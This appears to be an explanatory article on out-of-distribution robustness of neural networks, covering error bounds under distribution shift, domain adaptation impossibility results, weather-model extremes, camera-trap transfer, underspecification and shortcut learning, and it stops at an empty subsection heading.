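# Out-of-distribution robustness of neural networks: statistical bounds and mitigations

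## What does it mean for a neural network to fail out of distribution?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to a set of examples. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label. Its developers usually test it by counting its mistakes on labelled examples held back from training. This measures the network's accuracy on data like the test data. In use, the network may receive data from other cameras, patients, places or years, and it may then make many more mistakes than it did in the test. Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which a network keeps its accuracy when the data change in this way.

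The source distribution is the probability distribution behind the training and test data. The target distribution is that of the data the network meets in use, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A classifier's error rate under either distribution is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from that distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write this in a more general form, as an expected loss:

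ε_S(h) = E_S[ℓ(y, h(x))] and ε_T(h) = E_T[ℓ(y, h(x))]

Here h is the network, x is an input, y is its correct label, and S and T stand for source and target. For a classifier, the loss ℓ can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A network fails out of distribution when ε_T is much larger than ε_S. A single misclassified image from a new setting is weak evidence of this failure, because the network also misclassifies some images from the old setting.

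### What a test at hospital A establishes

Take an invented case. Hospital A has a classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into melanoma and benign. On 10,000 labelled test images from A it errs 500 times, a test error of 5%. The true error rate at A could be somewhat higher, because another 10,000 images would have given a slightly different count. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap. For n independent test images,

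P(true error ≥ test error + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which for n = 10,000 is about 0.012. With 95% confidence, then, the error rate at A is at most about 6.2%. The confidence refers to the draw of the test images: if A's staff repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, the limit would fall below the true error in at most one repetition out of twenty. (Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit, about 5.4%.)

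This result requires that the test images be independent draws from A's distribution and that nobody has used them to train or choose the network. The derivation covers only hospital A.

Now A's classifier moves to hospital B. Of B's images, 80% are like A's, with the same relation of label to image, and 20% come from a scanner type never seen at A. The error rate at B is therefore

0.8 × (error on A-like images) + 0.2 × (error on new-scanner images).

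A's test data provide information about only the first term. They can't be used to calculate a useful bound on the second without an assumption that links the new scanner's images to the old ones.

The 6.2% is a bound, a limit on the error rate that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. An estimate is weaker because nothing guarantees how close it is to the true error rate. For example, B's engineers might predict a 9% error rate from the classifier's confidence on unlabelled images from B, and they might be nearly right, but they couldn't rule out a much higher rate. A mitigation is meant to reduce errors or their harm, such as sending every new-scanner image to a dermatologist. It may help patients far more than any bound, but on its own it doesn't guarantee a limit on the remaining errors.

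### Kinds of shift

How much we can infer about B from A depends on which part of the distribution has changed. Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y) is the frequencies of the labels, and a vertical bar means "given".

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | B sees older patients, but a given image is as likely to show a melanoma as at A |
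| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Melanomas make up 10% of B's cases against 2% of A's, but look the same |
| Joint shift | possibly both p(x) and p(y \| x) | nothing need stay the same | B has a new scanner, and its pathologists use a stricter criterion for melanoma |

Label shift can change the best answer for the same image. Suppose a certain dark border appears in 80% of melanomas and 5% of benign lesions at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, a lesion with that border is a melanoma with probability 25% at A and 64% at B, because melanoma is more common at B.

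A change in the relation between inputs and labels is often called "concept shift", though usage varies. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) follows a taxonomy in which the term applies only if either the inputs or the class frequencies stay fixed, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows the inputs to change as well. The 2023 paper calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any method that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example in which every label in a two-class problem is reversed, so the old and new tasks contradict each other. A classifier with a 5% error rate on the old task has a 95% error rate on the new one, on identical inputs.

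### Inputs outside the support, and two measures of distance

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it, and the new scanner's images lie outside the support of A's distribution. Chen and Xia show that this is a worse problem than a shortage of data. The relation of label to input at A is defined only where A's distribution puts some probability. Elsewhere the relation is arbitrary, so the average disagreement between A's labelling and B's over B's images has no definite value, and no sample can estimate it. For a fifth of B's images, A's data cannot show whether the shift is a covariate shift or a joint one.

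Classifiers can fail out of distribution on images from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to record wildlife. These classifiers choose from a fixed list of species. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, points out that they may assign an animal missing from the list to the most similar category, unless the workflow includes an "unknown" option.

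Two quantities describe how far apart the distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Between A and B it is 0.2, because the event "this image comes from the new scanner" has probability 0 at A and 0.2 at B, and no other event differs by more. The density ratio is how many times likelier an input is under the target distribution than under the source. If a type of lesion made up 5% of source images and 15% of target images, and images of that type were distributed identically in both, their ratio would be 3. For A-like images at B the ratio is 0.8, and for new-scanner images it is infinite. The same shift can have a modest total variation distance and an unbounded density ratio, which matters for methods that depend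 on one of them.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a large real-world test, because temperatures keep occurring that no training archive contains. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*) compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which uses the physical equations of the atmosphere. The study counted a value in 2020 as a record if it was more extreme than every value for the same land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the networks' training data. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

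On all the 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the interval between a forecast and the moment it is for), and all three networks had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. On the records alone the order reversed. HRES had the smaller error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap at the shortest. The networks forecast record heat too low and record cold too high, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme training value. The pattern also appeared in 2018. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation. (The fit between records and training data is imperfect in one place: the GraphCast version behind the 2020 forecasts had training data up to 2019, so it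 may have seen precedents for some of its "records".)

One definition counts a test point as out of distribution when at least one variable lies outside its range in the training data. The definition uses these ranges instead of the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point, because finding the hull requires too much computation when there are many variables, and almost every test point may lie outside it.

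Scoring only the records that occurred selects events by their outcome, which makes the results harder to interpret. Within one grid cell and month, it amounts to an artificial label shift, because the evaluation keeps the rare outcomes and discards the rest. A network that minimises squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, and on days when a record falls, that mean is usually too mild. Even a network that extrapolated perfectly would therefore show some underprediction. Scoring this way also ignores false alarms, so it favours a model that forecasts records too often. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and added precision-recall curves, which do count false alarms, and HRES performed better on these too.

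Later work weakens the conclusion. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the first author of the original study, scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, the newer network Aurora, and HRES on 2022 weather against the same reference data. HRES again scored best on records that occurred, but did worse than all three networks at longer lead times on a score that also counts false alarms. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora missed 73%, with 29% false alarms, and GraphCast missed 70%, with 50% false alarms. The second score is also biased, because in the symmetric case it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which is a strange weighting for heatwave warnings.

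For the original three networks, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, by Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings after statistical recalibration. They fitted the recalibration on the same data they used for evaluation, so the result reflects how informative the forecasts could be, which may be better than what a user would have received.

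Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two networks that each issue a set of possible forecasts. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were above every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2, one of the two networks. WeatherNext2's advantage was smaller when measured against weather station data and inconsistent when measured against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues add that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

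The best-supported finding is that these models ranked differently on ordinary weather than in their raw forecasts of weather records that occurred. It is still unclear how much of the networks' error on records comes from extrapolation and how much comes from training them to forecast a mean.

### Animals in front of new cameras

*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) argues that researchers routinely use test scores to claim that a model will work elsewhere, and that this assumes the new data will vary in the same way as the test data. The article is a Perspective in *PLOS Biology* and reports no new experiments. Its most striking example is a fall in accuracy from about 97% to about 36% on camera-trap data.

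Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) ran the original experiment in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*. They assembled 2.98 million images from 18 studies in 10 US states and trained a network on a random 90% of them to recognise 58 species or groups of species, as well as empty images. They tested it on the remaining 10%, then on four collections from places that had contributed no training data.

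| Test images | Number of images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld 10% of the same studies | about 298,000 | 96.8% |
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% |
| ENA24 | 5,285 | 50.7% |
| Missouri | 5,008 | 36.3% |

For the first row, Hoeffding's inequality would give an error of at most 3.4% with 95% confidence if the images were independent. They probably were not, because a random split can put near-identical pictures from one camera in both the training and test sets. The error in Missouri was 63.7%. A larger test set from the original 18 studies would have tightened the bound without changing the Missouri error.

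O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite only the lowest of the four outside results. The spread among the four seems at least as informative, because the 96.8% can't be used to predict whether a new site will resemble Saskatchewan or Missouri. Accuracy also depended on the task. A second network, which only had to tell images with animals from empty ones, scored 97.3% on in-distribution images and still reached 91% to 94% in Tanzania, South Africa and New Zealand. Tabak and colleagues also found that accuracy on outside images rose with the number of studies in the training data. This experiment is not enough to support the claim by O'Shea-Wheller and Murray that most, if not all, current metrics of transferability are severely misleading outside highly constrained settings.

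Their practical advice is sounder. For now, they say, the only true evaluation for a given deployment is a test on data from that deployment. At hospital B, a random sample of 1,000 labelled images would give a limit on the error rate 3.9 percentage points above the error observed in the sample. That limit would cover images from the new scanner and would hold as long as B's mix of images stayed the same.

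## Why can the error on new data not be bounded without assumptions?

Suppose hospital B's staff want an upper limit on the classifier's error rate before anyone there has labelled an image. They have A's labelled images, none of which come from the new scanner, and they can collect as many unlabelled images from B as they like. They cannot calculate a reliable limit below 24% from these data, because two quite different hospitals would have produced the same data.

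### Two worlds with the same data

Take the error on A-like images to be exactly 5%, and let e be the error rate on the new scanner's images. With B's 80–20 mix,

error at B = 4% + 0.2 × e.

Two hypothetical worlds differ only in the correct labels of new-scanner images. In the matching world, the correct label of every such image is the one that the classifier gives, so e is 0% and the error at B is 4%. In the opposite world, the correct label is always the other one, so e is 100% and the error at B is 24%. A's labelled images have the same distribution in both worlds, because A has no new-scanner images. B's images also have the same distribution in both, because they are unlabelled and the worlds differ only in labels.

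A procedure for bounding the error takes these data, perhaps with some random numbers, and returns an upper limit. Because the data have the same distribution in both worlds, the limit does too. Suppose the limit is reliable, meaning that in either world it is at least as high as the true error in 95% of repetitions. The true error in the opposite world is 24%, so the limit must be at least 24% in 95% of repetitions. The same holds in the matching world, even though the true error there is only 4%.

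A million more unlabelled images would measure the new scanner's 20% share very precisely and show in great detail what its images look like, but they could not distinguish the two worlds, because both would produce the same images. The safest single estimate of B's overall error is 14%, which is 10 percentage points off in either world. A few labels would help far more. If a dermatologist labelled a random 200 of the new scanner's images, Hoeffding's inequality would limit e to at most 8.7 percentage points above the error rate in that sample. Since the new scanner supplies only 20% of the images, that margin amounts to 1.7 points of B's overall error.

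The opposite world is medically absurd, since a network that is right 95% of the time at A would have to be wrong about every image from the new scanner. The worlds in between are less absurd. For example, if the network were wrong on 30% of the new scanner's images, the error at B would be 10%. To rule out any of these worlds, B's staff need a reason from outside their data to believe something about the new scanner.

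Even the range from 4% to 24% depends on the assumption that A-like images have the same relation of label to image at B. If B's pathologists might use a different criterion for those images too, the argument applies to all of B's images and the range becomes 0% to 100%. The only bound that holds in every world is then vacuous, because any error rate satisfies it. Assuming covariate shift doesn't narrow the 4% to 24% range, because the new scanner's images lie outside the support of A's distribution and both worlds are compatible with the assumption.

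### The Ben-David bound

Domain adaptation is the study of how to learn from labelled source data for use on a target distribution with few or no labels. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the field its best-known error bound. Leaving aside sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the source error of the classifier h. The other two terms depend on the hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all networks with a given architecture.

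The H-delta-H divergence, d_HΔH, measures how different the source and target inputs look to the classifiers in H. Any two classifiers h and h′ in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|.

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. The name refers to the symmetric difference of two classifiers, the set of inputs on which they disagree.) The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves:

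λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)].

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too or h and h* disagree. Hence ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. Hence P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

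Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

The proof assumes nothing about the shift, which may seem to conflict with the two-worlds argument. There is no conflict, because λ contains a target error and so depends on labels that nobody at B has seen. The size of H determines where the uncertainty goes:

| Hypothesis class H | ½ d_HΔH | λ, matching world | λ, opposite world | Bound, matching world | Bound, opposite world |
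|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's network | 0% | 9% | 29% | 14% | 34% |
| Networks that can treat the new scanner's images separately | 20% | at most 9% | at most 9% | at most 34% | at most 34% |

When H contains only A's network, no two members disagree, so the divergence is zero. But λ is then the network's error at A plus its error at B, so the staff would need to know the error at B to bound it. In the larger class, some pair of networks disagrees on exactly the new scanner's images, so ½ d_HΔH is the full 20%. The class also contains a network that gives the same answers as A's network on familiar images and the opposite answers on the new scanner's images. In the opposite world, that network has an error of 5% at A and 4% at B, so λ is at most 9%.

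The larger class does not make λ observable. If the labels of the new scanner's images were as unpredictable as coin tosses, no classifier could get more than half of them right on average, and λ would be at least 10%. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, call this term non-estimable because measuring it usually requires some target labels. Of the 24 entries in their table of learning bounds, 16 include such a term. Several of these bounds replace the H-delta-H divergence with another distance measure, and some extend to losses other than a simple count of errors, but they still need information about the target labels.

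### Why the divergence is usually vacuous for deep networks

An earlier bound, from 2007, measured the shift in the inputs by total variation distance. Redko and colleagues give two objections to it: nobody can estimate this distance from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and it takes no account of H, which makes the bound loose. The H-delta-H divergence was meant to overcome both. Estimating it requires only unlabelled images. B's engineers would take equal numbers from A and B and look for the classifier that best tells the two hospitals apart, choosing among classifiers that answer "B" exactly where some two members of H disagree. Then

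estimated ½ d_HΔH = 1 − (error rate on A's images + error rate on B's images).

If the best classifier does no better than guessing, the two error rates add up to 1 and the estimate is 0. If it separates the hospitals perfectly, the estimate is 1 and the bound on the target error exceeds 100%.

Deep networks can often tell the two distributions apart well enough to make the bound vacuous. Images from two hospitals may differ in compression, colour balance or the ruler laid beside the lesion, and a flexible network can use any of these to identify the hospital. The divergence can then be close to its maximum even if none of these differences affects the diagnosis.

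Flexible networks can also memorise a finite sample, so they may separate two sets of images that came from the same distribution. The full version of the bound therefore allows for sampling error. With m unlabelled images from each hospital and confidence 1 − δ, the allowance is

4 × √((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where V is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a large network, each hospital would have to supply about 670 million images before this allowance alone fell below 100%.

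A simpler class of classifiers gives a smaller divergence. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two mixed clouds of points that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the divergence is small for the linear class and larger for the nonlinear one. But a simpler class may contain no classifier that does well in both domains, which makes λ larger.

Another response is to train the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both domains. This reduces the divergence between the features, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but the target error is not. For instance, training might align B's melanomas with A's benign lesions. The features would match and the error at A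 would be small, but λ, calculated on the features, would be large.

### The impossibility theorems

A loose bound doesn't rule out a better one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether a different algorithm could avoid depending on the divergence and λ. In their setting, a learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data and returns a classifier. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, the classifier's target error is close to the lowest target error of any classifier in H. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ.

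They proved that covariate shift plus a small divergence is not enough, and that covariate shift plus a small λ is not enough either. For each pair of assumptions there are source and target inputs that defeat every learner, however large its samples. Some labelling satisfies both assumptions and yet gives the learner's classifier a target error of at least 50%, with probability at least 50%. (The theorems put mild conditions on H. The one about a small divergence, for example, needs a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs.)

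One of their examples shows how covariate shift and a small divergence can hold together and still be useless. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1. H contains the threshold classifiers, each of which answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there upwards. Source and target points alternate along the line, say 1,000 of each, and every source point has the label 0 while every target point has the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains. Two threshold classifiers disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so half the divergence is just 0.001. Yet a threshold that makes no mistakes on the source gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong. The damage appears in λ, which is 0.999. (The paper's own formulas for the divergence and λ differ from these values by small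 constant factors, which don't affect the conclusion.)

The figure of 50% is easy to explain when source and target share no points. Any labelling of the target points and its exact reverse are then compatible with the same training data. A classifier with an error of 30% under one labelling has an error of 70% under the other, so whatever the learner returns has an error of at least 50% under at least one of them. One of the two labellings therefore gives the learner an error of at least 50% in at least half of all draws.

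A small λ alone does not guarantee a low target error either, but for a different reason. Suppose that half the source data lie at 0 with the label 1, the other half lie at 1 with the label 0, and all the target data lie at 0.5 and share one label. Cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.6 both classify the source perfectly. One of them also classifies the target perfectly, so λ is zero, but the learner cannot tell which one. The two cut-offs agree on every source point and disagree on every target point, so half the divergence is 1.

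If the divergence and λ are both small, the Ben-David bound already guarantees that a classifier with a small source error has a small target error, so the covariate shift assumption is unnecessary.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that the outcome of these examples would not change if the target points missing from the source had a very small source probability instead of none. They also note that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Two photographs of skin are practically never identical, so almost any labels in the two samples are consistent with covariate shift.

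The same paper examines reweighting, which gives more weight to the source examples that resemble the target data and then trains on the result. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training picks a cut-off of 0.7, which is wrong on only 10% of the source, while reweighting moves the cut-off to 1. If the target labels are 1, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to 0%. If they are 0, it raises the error from 0% to 100%. The learner sees the same data in both cases. (Redko and colleagues print the second target label as 1, but only 0 produces the errors they report.)

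Unlabelled target data can still help in some cases. Redko and colleagues describe a 2012 theorem by Ben-David and co-authors about learners that ignore such data and must return a linear classifier. Three points lie in a row, the outer two labelled 1 and the middle one labelled 0. The source distribution gives all three equal probability, while the target distribution includes only the middle point and one of the outer two. A linear classifier can correctly label the middle point and either outer point, but not all three. Without target data, the learner may choose the wrong outer point and get half the target inputs wrong. A few unlabelled target inputs would show which outer point the target distribution includes. They help here because the source labels cover every point in the target distribution.

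In the same year, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are usually cheaper. These results are about learning a good classifier. B's staff have a fixed classifier and want to bound its error, and the two-worlds argument applies directly to that problem.

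### What a guarantee costs when labels are missing

Instead of a single answer, a classifier can return a set of possible answers, called a prediction set. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the correct answer. Coverage is easy to guarantee at B, even without labels, because a system that always returns "melanoma or benign" is never wrong, but such a system is no use to a doctor. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how much less useful the sets must be to guarantee coverage without target labels. They require a minimum coverage for each class separately, so that good results on benign lesions cannot hide missed melanomas.

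Their Proposition 2 uses another pair of worlds. Suppose B sees 1,000 images, 200 of them from the new scanner, and 16 of the 800 A-like images show melanomas. In the first world every new-scanner image shows a melanoma, and in the second none does. The sets must cover 90% of melanomas in both worlds, and we treat the expected numbers as exact. In the first world B has 216 melanomas, so the sets must include "melanoma" for at least 194 of them. Only 16 of these can be A-like images, so at least 178 of the new scanner's 200 sets must include "melanoma".

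In the other world, the system receives the same images and source labels, so it produces the same sets. There, removing all 178 mentions of melanoma from the sets for the new scanner's images would not reduce the coverage of either class, so the average set is about 0.18 answers larger than it needs to be. Choosing the sets partly at random doesn't avoid this excess.

The proposition also covers many methods that build prediction sets from a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input according to the model. These methods include each answer whose score is at or below a threshold. If "melanoma" fits the new scanner's images worse than it fits most A-like images, the threshold must be higher in the world where the new scanner's images all show melanomas than in the world where none do. We cannot tell from unlabelled images which threshold is correct, so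 Han and colleagues propose estimating it with a labelled sample from the target.

### What the theorems leave open

These worst-case results show that some labelling defeats each method, but they don't measure how often such labellings occur in practice. Ben-David and colleagues write in the impossibility paper that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and they attribute its successes to some relationship between the domains. Han and colleagues likewise state their proposition for unrestricted joint shift.

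In experiments on real data, Han and colleagues set thresholds for 90% coverage on source data and then applied them to new data. When a network that recognises human actions moved to recordings from a different sensor, average coverage fell to 50%, and the worst class had 0%. When an image classifier moved from sketches to photographs, average coverage was 97%, but the worst class had only 46%. They say that the source thresholds alone could not have predicted such differences, and that this agrees with their theorem but does not prove it.

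An assumption makes a bound possible by ruling out some of the possibilities that fit the data. If B's engineers could justify assuming that the classifier errs on at most 30% of the new scanner's images, the error at B would be at most 10%. More general assumptions, such as label shift or a limit on the density ratio, restrict the possible labellings in the same way. Assuming covariate shift can also give a guarantee, but only if the source distribution covers every kind of input in the target, and the new scanner violates that condition. Other approaches use how often classifiers disagree on unlabelled data, or certify a model only when the data pass a test. They avoid the impossibility results by adding conditions or by sometimes giving no guarantee.

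Chen and Xia give a different error bound, which remains well defined when the target contains inputs never seen in the source. They compare each source input mainly with nearby target inputs, and they assume a limit on how quickly the network's output can change with its input. But they use labelled data to estimate how far the labelling has shifted, so B would still have to label some of its own images.

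Hospitals cannot check some of the assumptions used to prove error bounds. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a good assumption should be mathematically precise, strong enough to support a guarantee, and meaningful to an expert in the application, who could judge whether it holds. They thought very few of the assumptions in use in 2010 met all three requirements. A dermatologist might have a well-founded opinion on whether the new scanner changes the appearance of a melanoma, but probably not on the value of λ for a class of neural networks.

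## Why do networks with the same test score behave differently on new data?

Suppose hospital A trains its classifier twice on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Both networks have a test error of 5%. But on the new scanner's images at hospital B, one has an error rate of 10% and the other 50%, so their overall error rates at B are 6% and 14%. A's staff could not have used the test results to choose the better network because both had the same test error.

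Networks with the same test score can behave differently on new data because a large network usually has far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and many settings of the parameters fit the examples equally well. Two such settings can give the same predictions on familiar images but different predictions on unfamiliar ones. The data don't determine which setting training reaches, so the result can depend on details such as the random seed.

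### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and compared the copies on stress tests, which are test sets that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an accuracy of 75.9% on the photograph collection ImageNet, give or take 0.11 percentage points. Their accuracies varied far more on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs degraded by blur, noise and similar damage. The team also found underspecification when they tested networks on retinal photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera, and when they compared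 the results of skin-condition classifiers by skin type.

In a newer experiment with the same design, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion parameters. They trained it six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing the seed but starting from the same weights each time. On held-out audiobook speech, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they spanned 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest. Three runs of a version with eight billion parameters differed by up to 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

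The standard deviation of the error rate across random seeds, as a share of the average, was 1.1% on clean audiobook speech, 4.7% on harder audiobook speech and 18.6% on Common Voice. Harder speech accounts for some of this increase, but Ginjala and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from the change of domain.

For Black speakers in another test set, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for random variation in the test sample but not in training. The 6.2% limit for hospital A likewise applies to only one trained network, so A would need a new test if it retrained. Roughly doubling the training audio and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on the gaps between groups of speakers, but didn't remove it.

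*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) separates the effects of two of the things a random seed can control, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Both had about equally large effects on out-of-distribution accuracy but did not affect in-distribution accuracy. The largest group of models showed differences of at least 10% on new data, and the most extreme difference was above 90%.

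### Shortcuts

Networks with the same test score may rely on different features of the input. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If surgeons at one hospital draw ink marks around suspicious lesions, a network trained on images from there can learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma. Relying on ink doesn't help at a hospital where nobody marks lesions.

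Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They trained networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how often an image had its class's setting instead of a random one. Strong links between class and compression made the networks less accurate on ordinary photographs but more accurate on test photographs with the same links, so the networks were partly classifying images by their compression. Weak links made no noticeable difference to accuracy on ordinary photographs.

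Similar links between topic and camera settings exist in real image collections. On the web, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues selected sets of 6.4 million web images in which these links were stronger or weaker. Networks trained on the sets with stronger links were more easily misled by camera differences and worse at recognising content. If A used its best camera mainly for suspicious lesions, its classifier could learn to recognise the camera.

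Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which takes small steps that reduce the errors on the training data. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that this method can produce classifiers that use a shortcut even when the reliable features decide every case and the shortcut is not much simpler to learn. In the paper's tasks, a linear classifier could predict every label from the reliable features alone, and the shortcut was sometimes wrong. The paper identifies two mechanisms, which two small examples can illustrate.

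**Geometric skew.** Let r be a score for a lesion's shape that is positive for every melanoma and negative for every benign lesion. Let m be 1 if the lesion has an ink mark and −1 if it doesn't. At A, most melanomas have a mark and most benign lesions don't. Among these typical images, the hardest melanomas have r = 0.5 and the hardest benign lesions have r = −0.5. The exceptions (unmarked melanomas and marked benign lesions) are so few that none happens to be hard, and those closest to zero have r = 2 and r = −2.

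When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training by gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. A boundary that uses only r is 0.5 away from the nearest example. The boundary

0.8r + 0.6m = 0

is 1 away, so training favours it. It classifies every training image correctly. At a hospital that never marks lesions, m is always −1 and the score becomes 0.8r − 0.6, so the classifier misses every melanoma with r below 0.75, although r alone would have identified them all.

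Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by the reliable features alone, divided by the size needed to classify the whole training set in that way. In the example, ρ is 0.25. Under their conditions, the weight w on the shortcut satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

As exceptions become rarer, ρ approaches 0 and w must be close to 1 or larger. If the exceptions require weights as large as the whole set does, ρ is 1 and w cannot be positive. The theorem relies on larger samples requiring larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this pattern in real image collections but did not explain it.

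**Statistical skew.** Let r be 1 for every melanoma and −1 for every benign lesion, so that exceptions are as easy to classify as typical images. The max-margin classifier then ignores the ink, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach that classifier. Suppose ten of eleven images are typical and one is an exception. In the first step from zero weights, all eleven images increase the weight on shape. Ten increase the weight on ink and one decreases it, so the ink weight grows to 9/11, or 82%, of the shape weight.

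Later steps reduce this share ever more slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. For an idealised version with infinitely small steps and an exponential loss, the weights after time t are given by

w_r + w_m = ln(1 + 20t/11) and w_r − w_m = ln(1 + 2t/11).

The weight on ink is still 18% of the weight on shape at t = 1,000, and 9% at t = 1,000,000. The classifier would miss an unmarked melanoma with a faint shape signal (r = 0.1) at t = 1,000 but recognise it at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio generally falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and that it is larger at any given time when the shortcut is more strongly linked to the label.

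Nagarajan and colleagues tested this mechanism in neural networks by making two copies of each training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, so any effect had to come from the frequencies. On handwritten digits and small photographs, networks trained on the unbalanced set were less robust to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced set. The theorems cover only linear classifiers, and the researchers expect other mechanisms in harder tasks.

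### Do larger pretrained models still use shortcuts?

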